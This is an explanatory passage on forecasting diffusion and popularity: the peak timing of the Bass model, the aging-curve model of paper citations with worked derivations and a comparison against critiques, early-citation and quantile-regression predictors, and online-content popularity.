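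The curves at the start of this section show how much a forecast of the peak depends on the assumed ceiling. If a forecaster correctly assumes a ceiling of 1,000 but estimates a growth rate of 0.68 when the true rate is 0.70, the forecast puts the peak at 10.2 years, close to the actual 9.9. If the true ceiling is 100, the peak comes at 6.6 years, and the forecaster cannot tell from the first three years of sales that the assumed ceiling is wrong.

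Timing is also easier to forecast than the total. In that example, a ceiling ten times higher lengthens the time to the peak by only half, because the date depends on the logarithm of the ceiling. Errors in the Bass parameters can also partly cancel. If the forecast for the product with a ceiling of 1 million has Van den Bulte and Lilien's typical biases, the estimated ceiling is 20% too low, but the predicted peak comes after 5.8 years instead of 6.2, and predicted sales at the peak are only 2% too low.

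Tests on real products are less encouraging. Heeler and Hustad (1980), in *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables*, applied the Bass model internationally and found that it consistently predicted the peak too early and gave unstable estimates when data were limited. Gatignon and colleagues report that the study found larger errors abroad than in the United States, and that the model could not produce estimates at all for some series. Heeler and Hustad suggested that the records were too short and that communication and economic conditions differ between countries. Overestimating q would also be expected to make the predicted peak too early.

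The estimated peak date for CT scanners was steady in Bemmaor and Lee's data, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems because the data already included the peak. For tetracycline, the estimated peak date was still three to four months too early long after sales had peaked.

Some defenders attribute failed forecasts to changed circumstances rather than to the method. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, argues that an S-curve forecast holds as long as future events are of the same types as those in the period covered by the data. If competitors often launched strong products during that period, another launch does not invalidate the forecast. This condition is reasonable for a long record, but a product with three years of sales may not yet have been through a recession or a price war.

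### How many observations, and how near the peak?

Lilien and his co-authors ask for at least four observations. That is the minimum for fitting the curve, and meeting it does not indicate that the forecast will be accurate. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) warns that every estimation method is unreliable with few observations. The position of the last observation on the curve matters at least as much as the number of observations.

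Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, write that most methods can't forecast reasonably until sales reach their inflection point, where sales are still rising but the yearly increases start to shrink. In the example with a ceiling of 1 million, the product reaches this point after about three years, at 15% of its ceiling. Golder and Tellis describe Bass forecasts as especially inaccurate before the inflection point and still inaccurate between it and the peak. Goldsmith and Sachs (2025), in *Spare part demand forecasting in every phase*, cite research showing that estimates are stable only when the data include the peak. They got better forecasts before the peak by pooling records from 175 car parts, an approach that a later section covers.

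The most precise rule comes from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994), which reports fits to about 35,000 simulated logistic curves. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one in 90% of cases. Sales peak halfway up a logistic curve, so this rule also requires data up to the peak. It assumes that the product follows a logistic curve, and real products often don't.

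The rule is also hard to apply, because a forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can't know whether the data cover half the curve. If the estimated ceiling is too low, the data seem to cover more of the curve than they do. Modis warns that all fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings, and compensates by running several fits and choosing the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, ten years later his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low, though he points out that this was within the expected margin.

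These results suggest that forecasting the total to within about 20% requires roughly ten observations, including the peak and preferably a few after it. With annual data, that takes about a decade, or longer if sales peak late. In Bemmaor and Lee's annual series, sales peaked between 5 and 31 years after the start.

Monthly figures provide more observations but don't show any more of the curve. Peers, in *Econometric Advances in Diffusion Models*, compared the main estimation methods and found that none worked well at every data frequency, although a new method proposed in the same work had less bias. Srinivasan and Mason showed that the maximum likelihood method also seriously underestimates margins of error, which can give false confidence in a forecast. It accounts only for sampling error and ignores other sources of error, such as the effects of price and advertising.

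Rooftop solar power in Catalonia shows how hard it is to judge a forecast even after the peak. In *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026) fitted a logistic curve to eight years of home installations, which peaked in January 2023. They estimated a ceiling of 118,600 installations, with a standard error of only 1,200. By May 2024 Catalonia had 112,086 installations, 102,858 of them small enough to count as residential. The forecast implies that the residential market was about 87% full, in a region of some 8 million people. The ceiling may be right, since many Catalans live in apartments. But Callau-Boix and colleagues also found that public perception strongly affected adoption, so part of the slowdown in 2023 could reflect fading interest rather than a shortage of remaining buyers.

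## How does the aging-curve model forecast a paper's lifetime citations?

In the Bass model, sales slow because fewer potential buyers remain. Scientific papers have no fixed market, since researchers keep publishing and any new paper could cite an old one, yet citations to almost every paper dwindle. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, attributed this decline to fading novelty and built the aging-curve model around that idea.

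### The parts of the model

The model combines cumulative advantage, aging and fitness. Wang and colleagues gave evidence of cumulative advantage in an early draft, which showed that the number of new citations a physics paper received in a year rose in proportion to the number it already had.

Aging works against this, because later work absorbs or replaces a paper's ideas. To measure aging separately, Wang and colleagues took papers that all had 20 citations and recorded how old each was when the next one came. The logarithm of the age followed a bell curve. The age itself therefore has a lognormal distribution, which rises quickly to a peak and then declines slowly:

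f(t) = e^(−(ln t − μ)²/(2σ²)) / (σt√(2π))

Here t is the paper's age. Immediacy, μ, determines how soon the response comes, and longevity, σ, determines how slowly it decays.

Fitness, λ, is the strength of a paper's appeal. Wang and colleagues infer it from the paper's citations rather than judging its quality, so it describes how other researchers responded, and nobody can determine it on the day the paper appears.

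Shen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes*, give the clearest version of the growth equation, with c for citations so far:

dc/dt = λ × f(t) × (m + c)

The constant m gives every paper a head start. Without it, a paper with no citations would never gain any. Bass solved the same problem for new products by adding p. Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, objected that the original derivation has this flaw and so implies zero citations for every paper. The objection doesn't apply to the equation above because it includes m.

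Wang and colleagues set m to 30, roughly the number of references in a typical paper. The choice has little effect on forecasts. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the average error was 7.6% with m at 10 and 7.9% with m at 50. But average fitness fell from 1.47 to 0.55 over the same range, so fitness values are comparable only between studies that use the same m.

### Deriving the lifetime total

To solve the growth equation, divide both sides by m + c:

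dc/(m + c) = λ f(t) dt

Integrating from publication, when c = 0, gives

ln((m + c)/m) = λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It is 0.5 at x = 0, 0.84 at x = 1 and 0.98 at x = 2, and it approaches 1 as x grows. In this model it is the share of its novelty that a paper has used up by age t. Rearranging gives the number of citations at any age:

c(t) = m(e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1)

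After a long enough time Φ is practically 1, whatever the values of μ and σ, so

lifetime total = m(e^λ − 1)

A paper's citations accumulate like compound interest. The head start m is the opening deposit, and λ is the sum of the interest rates over the life of the account. The aging curve determines when the bank pays the interest, which affects the balance along the way but not the final balance.

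So the total depends only on fitness, λ, which plays the same role as M in the Bass model. This follows from how Wang and colleagues set up the model, not from the data. The area under the aging curve is always 1, so slower aging spreads a paper's appeal over more years without increasing it. If slow aging does bring a paper more citations in total, its fitted λ will be higher.

Compounding makes lifetime citations rise much faster than fitness. A fitness of 1 gives 51.5 citations, a fitness of 2 gives 192, and a fitness of 3 gives 573. For little-cited papers, compounding barely matters. At a fitness of 0.25 it adds only one citation, for a total of 8.5, and Wang and colleagues treat this as the point where cumulative advantage begins to matter.

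### A worked example

For one physics paper, Wang and colleagues estimated λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. Time must be in days here, because e^7.38 is 1,604. That is a plausible 4.4 years in days, but it would be sixteen centuries if the unit were years. Five years is 1,826 days, so

(ln 1,826 − 7.38) / 1.2 = 0.108

Φ(0.108) = 0.543

c = 30 × (e^(2.87 × 0.543) − 1) ≈ 113 citations

At thirty years, Φ is 0.945 and the paper has 422 of its 499 lifetime citations. Published values of μ are easy to misread because the unit of time varies. *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (Wang, Mei and Hicks, 2014), a critique discussed in the next section, calls values above 5 unreasonably large. That makes sense only if time is measured in years, in which case the example's μ is about 1.5.

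Wang and colleagues' description of e^μ as the time a paper takes to collect the bulk of its citations is misleading for highly cited papers. For the example paper, e^μ is 4.4 years. By then it has lost half its novelty but has only 96 citations, or 19% of its lifetime total, because citations compound and most of the growth comes later. It takes eleven years to reach half its lifetime total.

The exponential also magnifies errors. Raising λ from 2.87 to 3.2, an increase of 11%, lifts the lifetime total by 41%, to 706. If μ and σ stayed the same, the paper would have 141 citations at five years instead of 113, and a forecaster would notice. But the forecaster has to estimate μ and σ too, and small changes in them can hide the difference:

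| Years since publication | λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38, σ = 1.2 | λ = 3.2, μ = 7.55, σ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 33 | 33 |
| 3 | 58 | 58 |
| 4 | 85 | 85 |
| 5 | 113 | 113 |
| 10 | 231 | 245 |
| 20 | 363 | 425 |
| 30 | 422 | 524 |
| Lifetime | 499 | 706 |

The two curves stay within one citation of each other for five years. Even if citations arrived independently, a count of 113 would typically vary by about 11 by chance, so five years of data are not enough to distinguish the curves. The Bass model is ill-conditioned in the same way before sales peak, but here the problem remains at year five even though yearly citations on the first curve peak just after year four.

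Shen and colleagues found that the model did well on most papers but made very large errors on a handful, which they attributed to the model's exponential dependence on fitness. They reduced these errors by pulling extreme estimates of fitness towards the average for all papers.

### Thousands of papers on one curve

Wang and colleagues tested the model mainly on the *Physical Review* journals, which published 463,348 papers between 1893 and 2010. If the model is right, every paper's citation history should follow the same curve, Φ, when ln(1 + c/m)/λ is plotted against (ln t − μ)/σ using that paper's own parameters.

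They plotted 7,775 papers from 1950 to 1980 that had more than 30 citations within thirty years, and the citation histories collapsed onto one curve. So did those of papers that twelve prominent journals published in 1990, including 842 in *Science*. This is good evidence that one family of curves can describe both papers whose citations rise quickly and then fall and papers whose citations build slowly. But the plot doesn't test forecasting, because each paper's three parameters come from the same history that is plotted. The 30-citation minimum also leaves out most physics papers.

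Another test compared papers from *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*, three journals with very different average citation rates. Papers with a fitness of about 1 had different citation counts in the first few years but converged by year 20, as the formula predicts. This result is less impressive if the fitness estimates used the full twenty years of data, since choosing papers with equal fitness would then be nearly the same as choosing papers with equal totals. Papers that all had five to nine citations after two years later diverged, so two-year counts can mislead.

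Separating fitness from immediacy can explain some puzzling changes in journal rankings. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations in a year to its papers from the previous two years. Between 1998 and 2006, the impact factor of *Cell* fell from 38.7 to around 30, while that of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 28.7 to about 50. Yet between 1996 and 2005 the model's estimate of lifetime citations per paper rose for both, from 366 to 573 for *Cell* and from 300 to 812 for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in *Cell*'s impact factor to an increase in e^μ from 2.4 years to 4, which meant that more of its citations came too late to count. This explanation is plausible, but the figures of 573 and 812 are themselves forecasts, because the 2005 papers were at most eight years old when the study appeared.

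### The prediction envelope

To test the model's forecasts, Wang and colleagues fitted it to the first five or ten years of each paper's citations and then predicted the count at year 30. They used 4,492 *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s that had at least ten citations within five years, which excluded papers that were slow to gain citations. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) found that only 21% of papers in a similar sample from 1960 to 1968 met this threshold.

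Each forecast came with an envelope, a band around the most likely path that reflects the uncertainty in λ, μ and σ and is wider when the early record is short or noisy. Wang and colleagues counted a paper as inside the envelope if its actual total was within two standard deviations of the forecast, as it was for 93.5% of papers. They give the training period for this result as five years in the article's text but ten years in a figure caption, so the forecasts were for either 25 or 20 years ahead.

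If errors follow a bell curve, a band of two standard deviations on each side should contain about 95% of outcomes. The 93.5% result is close to that, which suggests that the model's stated uncertainty is about right. It doesn't show that the errors are small, because a wide enough band contains most outcomes even if the forecasts are poor. The article shows envelopes for just three papers, and these extend only one standard deviation each way. With five years of data, one of the three papers still fell outside its envelope because the model forecast too many citations.

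Shen and colleagues, who include all three of the model's inventors, measured the errors directly. With ten years of data and their correction for extreme fitness, the average error over the following ten years was about 8% for papers from the 1960s. This figure understates the error in predicting new citations, because the totals include citations the forecaster had already seen. In the worked example, an 8% error in the total at year 20 would be a 22% error in the citations gained during the second decade.

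### Comparison with logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves

Wang and colleagues used the same 1960s papers to compare the aging-curve model with the three growth curves from earlier sections. They grouped the papers by their actual citation count at year 30 and looked at the middle half of each model's forecasts. The aging-curve model's range included the actual count whether the training period was five years or ten. The ranges for the logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves never did, because these curves consistently forecast too few citations. After ten years of training, more than half of the papers exceeded the forecast from each of these three curves by over two standard deviations.

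The main reason is that real citations tail off more slowly than the logistic, Bass or Gompertz curves predict. The logistic curve is symmetric, so its yearly count falls as quickly as it rose. The Bass curve can be lopsided, but its later decline is exponential, meaning that the yearly count falls by the same percentage every year. Wang and colleagues describe the Gompertz decline as even faster, though its formula also leads to an exponential decline eventually.

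In the worked example, the paper's total reaches 422 citations on the aging curve, but Bass's regression on the first ten yearly totals from that curve gives a ceiling of about 280, only 50 more than the paper already has. Yearly citations on the Bass curve eventually fall by more than a quarter each year, whereas on the aging curve they fall by about 7% a year between years 20 and 30.

The comparison gives the aging-curve model some advantage because Wang and colleagues chose the lognormal shape after studying citations in the same journals. The count of papers beyond two standard deviations can also rise because a model's uncertainty range is too narrow, not only because its forecasts are inaccurate. But independent work supports the ranking. Reia and Fontanari used the first ten years of citations to 4,669 physics papers to forecast their citations fifty years after publication. They compared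 the aging-curve model with an epidemic model, which treats citations as infections passed from earlier papers to later ones, and found that the epidemic model performed almost identically to the Bass model.

Reia and Fontanari sorted the papers into four classes by how early their citations came. With all fifty years of data, the aging-curve and epidemic models fitted almost equally well. With only ten years, the aging-curve forecasts were clearly better in every class except the one with the earliest citations. The forecasts differed much more than the fits because the models differ mostly in the tail, the late citations that early data don't include.

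### Second bursts and late recognition

Wang and colleagues name two kinds of paper that the model cannot handle. Some get a second burst of citations because of an outside event, as superconductivity papers did after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. Others gain recognition only after decades. Citations to the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks took off about forty years after publication, when network science became a field. The model cannot account for renewed interest in an old paper because it keeps fitness fixed and only lets novelty decline.

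These exceptions are common among the most successful papers. The slowest-rising class in Reia and Fontanari's sample held 8% of the papers, but about 60% of that class ranked among the most cited tenth. The model's average error for these papers was about 40%. *Uncovering the universal dynamics of citation systems* (2025) reports late recognition in patents and American court decisions as well as in papers, and proposes a model to account for it.

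### Other aging models for papers and patents

All the parts of the aging-curve model had appeared in earlier work. In *Citation models and research evaluation*, Traag (2022) traces the combination of cumulative advantage and aging to Dorogovtsev and Mendes in 2000. In Burrell's 2001 model, each paper has its own citation rate, which fades with age, and the lifetime total again depends only on that rate. Eom and Fortunato combined cumulative advantage, aging and fitness in 2011, but they added fitness to the citation count, whereas Wang and colleagues multiply the count by it. Eom and Fortunato also used their model only to explain how citations are distributed across many papers. Wang and colleagues' advance in 2013 was to fit such a model to individual papers and forecast each one's citations.

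The lognormal shape fits citation data fairly well. *The Time Dimension of Science* (2017), which Wang co-wrote, found that the model accurately predicts the distribution of citation ages. But Traag notes that nobody has explained why aging should be exactly lognormal, and other studies fit exponential or power-law declines. Parolo and colleagues found in 2015 that attention to papers fades faster than it used to, but at a steady rate if one measures time by the number of new papers instead of in years. Values of μ and σ from 1960s physics may therefore give poor forecasts for papers in a field that is publishing much more.

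Traag also doubts that citation records alone can establish cumulative advantage. Suppose one paper gets ten citations every year and another gets two. After five years they have 50 and 10, and in the sixth year they gain ten and two more. New citations are proportional to old ones, although the old ones did nothing to attract them. Differences in fitness can therefore look like cumulative advantage. This may not harm a forecast, but it makes λ hard to interpret, because its fitted value depends on how much of the growth the model attributes to earlier citations.

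Patents cite earlier patents much as papers cite earlier papers, and researchers have modeled both in similar ways. *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks* multiplies an aging function by a cumulative advantage proportional to existing citations. In *Modeling innovation by a kinetic description of the patent citation system*, the advantage is stronger. The citation rate rises as the 1.2th power of the citation count, so a patent with twice as many citations gains new ones 2.3 times as fast.

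Higham, Governale and colleagues (2016), in *Fame and Obsolescence*, followed about 189,000 American patents granted in 1998 through the end of 2007. After adjusting for growth in the number of patents, they could split the citation rate into two factors:

citation rate = A₀e^(−t/τ) × (k^α + f₀)

Here k is the number of citations so far, α measures the strength of cumulative advantage and f₀ is a head start like m. Across six fields of technology, α was between 1.13 and 1.20 and τ was between 5.1 and 5.9 years. For patents with the same number of citations, the rate of new citations therefore halves roughly every four years.

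The model is less useful for early forecasting because the exponential decline begins only after about two and a half years. Before then, patents receive more citations than the formula predicts, and Higham and colleagues could not explain why. They also dropped patents from the analysis once their citations passed the 95th percentile, so the results provide little evidence about the most cited patents.

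The head start is only 1 to 2 in the patent model, compared with 30 in the aging-curve model. A first citation therefore raises an electronics patent's citation rate by more than half, but a paper's by only about 3%. Part of the gap probably arises because the patent model has no fitness term, so the effects of differences in quality are counted as cumulative advantage. To address this, *Ex-ante measure of patent quality reveals intrinsic fitness for citation-network growth* (2019) estimated each patent's fitness from its own attributes and divided its citation rate by that estimate. A product of aging and cumulative advantage still fitted the adjusted rates best. Unlike λ, this fitness estimate doesn't require waiting for the first citations.

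## Does the aging-curve model beat a simple count of early citations?

The simplest way to forecast a paper's long-run citations is to count the ones it already has. The aging-curve model requires estimating three parameters, so it is worth using only if it forecasts better than the count. Within a year of the model's publication, critics reported that it did worse. In later tests, it did better for well-cited papers with ten years of history, especially when the fitting method limited extreme estimates of fitness. Those tests don't cover forecasts from only one or two years of citations, which are the forecasts universities and funders most want.

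### The 2014 critique and the reply

Wang, Mei and Hicks tried to replicate the model's results and called the outcome discouraging. (Jian Wang, the first author, is not the Dashun Wang who helped invent the model.) For 14.75% of papers they got a μ above 5 and a λ above 10, with enormous forecast errors. They concluded that short-term citations approximated long-term citations better than the model did.

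Taken literally, those parameter values are implausible. A fitness of 10 implies a lifetime total of 30 × (e¹⁰ − 1), or about 661,000 citations. If time is in years, a μ of 5 means the paper takes e⁵, or about 148, years to lose half its novelty.

Yet a fitting program can produce such values from an ordinary record. Suppose a paper gains eight or nine citations a year for five years. With time in years, the model fits this record with λ = 3, μ = 2.63 and σ = 1.82. It fits about equally well with λ = 10, μ = 5 and σ = 2.5, and the two curves are within one citation of each other at the end of each of the five years. By year 30 the first curve reaches 190 citations and the second 379, and their lifetime totals are 573 and 661,000. The paper's citations haven't begun to slow, so its record contains almost no information about how many it will eventually receive.

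*Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), by the model's inventors, attributes the errors to overfitting, which means treating random fluctuations in a short record as a real pattern. It states that standard regularization methods, which keep parameters from taking extreme values, avoid the problem. It also reports that the model can identify the papers at risk and outperformed the simple count with or without the correction.

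Shen and colleagues describe how such a correction works. It adds a prior, an assumption about which values of fitness are likely before anyone looks at the paper's own record. Without a prior, the best estimate of fitness is

λ = n / X

where n is the number of citations so far and X measures the paper's exposure. X adds up the novelty the paper has used, weighting each portion by m plus the citations the paper had at the time. Shen and colleagues assumed that fitness follows a gamma distribution across all papers, and estimated its two parameters, α and β, from the whole collection. The estimate then becomes

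λ = (α + n) / (β + X)

The prior moves a paper's estimated λ towards the average, α/β, but has little effect if the paper has a long record. For *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s, the published mean and variance imply an α of about 5.3 and a β of about 6.8. The paper in the example has 42 citations and a fitted λ of 10, so X is 4.2. The prior reduces λ to (42 + 5.3)/(4.2 + 6.8) = 4.3, which cuts the lifetime forecast from 661,000 to about 2,200, even before the program readjusts μ and σ. Without the prior, a paper with no citations has an estimated fitness of zero, so the model forecasts that nobody will ever cite it.

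The critique shows that outsiders who applied the published method could get nonsensical forecasts for about one paper in seven. It is weaker evidence about the typical paper, because a few wild forecasts can dominate an average error. The reply identifies a remedy, but a warning that a paper is prone to overfitting only partly helps a funder who still needs a forecast for it. The two sides also disagree on whether the uncorrected model beats the simple count, possibly because they used different samples or averaged the errors differently.

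### Tests against simple rules

Reia and Fontanari independently compared the growth models' fifty-year forecasts with a naive rule that no paper will gain any more citations after year ten. The rule gave the best forecasts for 36.1% of the papers, the group that had received more than half of its fifty-year citations within two years. The aging-curve model was significantly better than the naive rule for the rest.

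The naive rule is easy to beat, though, because it can never forecast growth. A fairer comparison is with a regression, fitted to other papers, that predicts the logarithm of a paper's later total from the logarithm of its early total. Shen and colleagues compared this regression with the aging-curve model on 8,991 papers from three *Physical Review* collections. Without the prior, the model predicted more papers' totals to within 10% than the regression did, but a few large misses raised its average error. With the prior, it did better than the regression on both measures, and its advantage was larger for forecasts further ahead.

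The regression even had an unfair advantage, since Shen and colleagues trained it on the later citations of other papers in the same collection, while a forecaster would have to use an older collection. But the test covered only papers with more than ten citations in their first five years, and every forecast started from ten years of data. Shen and colleagues were also testing a model they had invented. Even with the prior, the model's average error on papers in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, a prestigious journal, rose from 7.5% for the 1950s to 12% for the 1980s. Shen and colleagues attribute this to citations becoming more unequal.

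### How much an early count reveals

Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations*, measured how well much shorter records predict later citations. They followed 293,538 publications from 2010 to 2012 with at least one author based in Italy. They divided each publication's citations by the average for its field and year, so that mathematics papers could be compared fairly with biomedical papers, which tend to be cited more.

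Impact after 11 years had a correlation of 0.39 with impact in the year of publication and 0.72 with impact two years after publication. Squaring these correlations gives the R² of the best straight-line forecast, 0.15 and 0.52 respectively. Waiting two years therefore turns a poor forecast into a moderately good one, though part of the gain is automatic because the 11-year total includes the early citations.

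An older and broader study by Jian Wang, cited in *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman, 2015), found a similar pattern. It covered all publications from 1980 in the Web of Science, a large citation database. The rank correlation between early citations and citations after 31 years was 0.266 in year 1 and 0.756 in year 3. Such similar results thirty years apart suggest that the pattern is not limited to Italy or to recent papers.

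### Readers, journals and open access

Abramo and colleagues also tested whether other information improves the forecast. The most useful was the number of readers on Mendeley, a program where researchers save papers they may want to use. They also tested the journal's impact factor, whether the paper was free to read, its length and number of references, and facts about its authors and funding.

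The regressions by Abramo and colleagues have R² values from 0.67 to 0.98, but these are not shares of the variation in outcomes. The reported degrees of freedom imply that the regressions have no constant term, in which case statistical software usually calculates R² relative to a forecast of zero for every paper, rather than the average. Suppose three papers score 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Forecasting 1.0 for all of them gives an R² of 0.97 relative to zero, but 0 relative to the average. The reported values also come from the same publications used to fit the regressions.

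The typical size of the errors is a better guide. The table shows it on a logarithmic scale for forecasts made at different times, so only the comparisons between entries matter:

| Years since publication | Field and early citations | With journal added | With readers, open access and the rest added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.427 | 0.396 | 0.363 |
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.305 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
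| 3 | 0.198 | 0.197 | 0.193 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.117 |

In the year of publication, the extra information cuts the typical error by 15%, and about half of that comes from the journal alone. The reduction falls to 4% after two years and under 2% after six. Waiting one year and using only field and citations gives a smaller error than using everything in the year of publication. The extra data are therefore useful for a decision in the first few months, but add little for someone who can wait.

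The regression weights change in the same way. At the start, reader counts have slightly more weight than citations, 0.278 against 0.243. This makes sense if researchers save a paper when they begin a project and cite it only when they publish. By year six, the weight on readers has fallen to 0.070 and the weight on citations has risen to 0.976. The journal's weight drops from 0.285 to zero by year four. Open access starts with a small weight, 0.035, which falls by about nine-tenths by year six.

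Abramo and colleagues interpret the last result as a sign that open access mainly has a short-term effect. But the weights would also fade if open access had a lasting effect that early citations already reflected. If free access brings a paper extra readers in its first two years, their citations are already in its two-year count, and knowing that the paper was free adds nothing to the prediction. For the same reason, the regression only weakly supports their advice that researchers should choose prominent journals and consider open access to increase their impact. Prominent journals also select papers that other researchers would have cited anyway.

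### Forecasting a range

Two papers with the same early record can have very different futures. Traag makes the related point that any one paper could have ended up with a different number of citations. Stegehuis and colleagues therefore forecast a whole probability distribution for each paper instead of a single number. They used 56,207 physics papers from 1984 and two predictors, the journal's impact factor J and the number of citations c by the end of the following year. Their formula is

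forecast = C × J^β × (c + 0.5)^γ

Adding 0.5 to the early citation count keeps the forecast above zero for papers that nobody has cited yet. If γ were 0.5, for example, a paper with four early citations would have a forecast three times as high as one with none in the same journal, because 4.5 is nine times 0.5 and the square root of nine is three.

Stegehuis and colleagues used quantile regression to fit this formula separately for each level of success, from the 50th percentile to the 99th. Ordinary regression would fit it once, to the typical paper. For the 95th percentile, quantile regression penalizes a forecast that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so about 95% of papers fall below the best-fitting curve. Together, the curves show the citation count a paper has an even chance of passing, the count it has a 5% chance of passing, and so on.

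Stegehuis and colleagues predicted only citations from 1986 onwards, so the early citations used as a predictor were not also counted in the outcome. Using both early citations and the journal's impact factor gave more accurate results than using either alone. Among papers in journals with an impact factor of 2.5, for instance, a forecast from the journal alone was too high for those with no early citations and too low for those with five. The relative strength of the two predictors varies by field. Stegehuis and colleagues mention a ranking of Italian universities in which journal impact factors predicted long-run impact better than early citations did in mathematics and computer science.

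A version of the model fitted to physics papers from 1990 was used to forecast citations for papers from 2000. Only about 43% of these fell below their predicted median, when half should have. The forecasts were too low because reference lists had grown longer, so the average paper received more citations. Dividing every count by the average for its year removed the error. However, the average ten-year total for papers from 2000 was unknown until 2010, so the corrected method can forecast only how a paper will compare with others of the same age. To predict the number of citations, a forecaster also has to predict how citation habits will change.

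Stegehuis and colleagues used few predictors because they intended their model for research evaluation. They left out page counts and the length of reference lists, both of which Abramo and colleagues include, because researchers who knew the formula could pad their papers. They also left out the authors' past success, since including it would give established researchers a better forecast for the same early record.

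### Why the most cited papers are hard to spot

Early signals are least informative about the papers that end up most cited. Wang and colleagues found that early and long-term citations correlate for most papers, but that the correlation breaks down for those with the most long-term citations. In the forecasts by Stegehuis and colleagues, β and γ shrink at higher percentiles, so the journal and the early count both make less difference there.

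The shape of the distribution makes this worse. Stegehuis and colleagues found that citation totals have a Pareto tail even among papers with the same early count, or from journals with the same impact factor, so very large totals are rare but not negligible. If the tail exponent is 2, as some of the estimates Traag reviews suggest, the 99th percentile is 2.2 times the 95th, and the top paper in a thousand has at least seven times as many citations as the 95th percentile. The two predictors can't distinguish that paper from the others in its group.

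Another reason is that papers collect their citations at different speeds. After two years, papers in the fastest of Reia and Fontanari's four groups had received on average more than 50% of their fifty-year totals, compared with 24% and 14% in the middle two groups and 7% in the slowest. Yet the citation counts at two years were similar in all four groups. A paper with ten citations after two years might therefore have fewer than 20 after fifty years if it belongs to the fastest group, and about 140 if it belongs to the slowest.

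The slowest group was small, but it supplied nearly half of the most cited tenth of papers. A committee that picked winners after two years would have had little chance of recognizing that group's most successful papers.

Reia and Fontanari's conclusion that short-term citation counts are useless for evaluating research is too strong if the aim is to compare large groups of papers. Stegehuis and colleagues quote a study of papers from 1993 in six scientific fields, which found that early counts can be predictive "across reasonably large samples of research publications (not individual papers)". Errors on single papers partly cancel in a large sample, but not when a committee is judging one researcher with a dozen recent papers or looking for the next breakthrough.

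### Sleeping beauties

The extreme cases are sleeping beauties, papers that hardly anyone cites for years until they suddenly become popular. Citations to Eugene Garfield's 1955 paper proposing citation indexes, for example, rose sharply only after 2000, when interest in citation networks grew. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, report that more than 7% of papers in multidisciplinary journals can count as sleeping beauties, compared with 2 to 3% in specialized fields such as physics, chemistry and biology. These percentages depend on how long a paper must go unnoticed, and how sharply its citations must then rise, to qualify.

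According to Physics Today's *Model predicts future citation rate for recently published journal articles*, the 6.5% of papers that fell outside the aging-curve model's predicted range were slow to gain citations and became significant more than five years after publication. If most misses are like this, the model fails mainly on papers that mattered more than expected. The test had also already excluded most true sleeping beauties by requiring at least ten citations.

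Wang and Barabási write that adding a second peak to the model helps to predict about 90% of the atypical cases. The extra peak is most useful once the second rise has started. Before then, a sleeping beauty's record looks like that of a paper that will never attract many citations, and an event in another field often triggers the later rise. Wang and Barabási also cite research suggesting that the further a discovery departs from accepted ideas, the longer recognition takes.

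Wang and Barabási warn that a forecast could be self-fulfilling, because researchers and funders may abandon an idea with a poor forecast. A sleeping beauty would then have less chance of being recognized later, and the forecast would seem right.

### Online mentions and the text itself

Tweets arrive within days of publication, long before most citations. Abramo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Eysenbach, which found that papers with more tweets in their first few days later received more citations. They caution that some fields and types of paper get much less attention on social media than others, and they did not include tweets in their own regressions. The association is weak evidence that tweets improve forecasts. To show that, tweets would have to improve a forecast that already uses the journal and the number of Mendeley readers, both of which are also available early. Abramo and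 colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Thelwall and Nevill, which found that combining several early measures can help, particularly for interdisciplinary papers that attract attention before they attract citations.

*Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (2022) forecasts a paper's citations from its influence on the language of its field soon after publication. Like an early citation count, this measure depends on how other researchers have responded to the paper. The 2022 paper warns against using the measure for hiring, promotion or funding because doing so would overvalue fashionable topics and penalize work that matters deeply to a small community, a bias that citation counts share.

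Researchers could make a forecast from a paper's text on the day the paper appears. They have linked citations to a paper's topic, keywords and mix of new and familiar ideas. More recently, some have used artificial intelligence to forecast a paper's influence, but Abramo and colleagues note that this work has so far covered only individual disciplines.

A large language model is difficult to test on this task because its training data may include later articles that praise or cite the paper in question. Its forecast would then be partly recall. Removing the title and authors may not help if the model can still identify the paper from its ideas. A clean test needs papers published after the training data end, and for a recent model those papers have had only a year or two to collect citations.

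## How soon can the popularity of online content be forecast?

A post can reach most of its audience in a day, whereas it takes years to tell how well cited a physics paper will be. On sites where attention fades quickly, forecasts of an item's final popularity become fairly accurate within hours, and sometimes within minutes. Forecasters have to wait days on sites where people keep finding old items through search.

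### Multiplying the early count

The simplest method assumes that every item on a site grows by the same factor, apart from random variation. Szabo and Huberman (2008), in *Predicting the popularity of online content*, tested it on YouTube and on Digg, a site where users submitted links, mostly to news, and voted for those they liked. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding:

ln(later count) = ln(early count) + constant + random error

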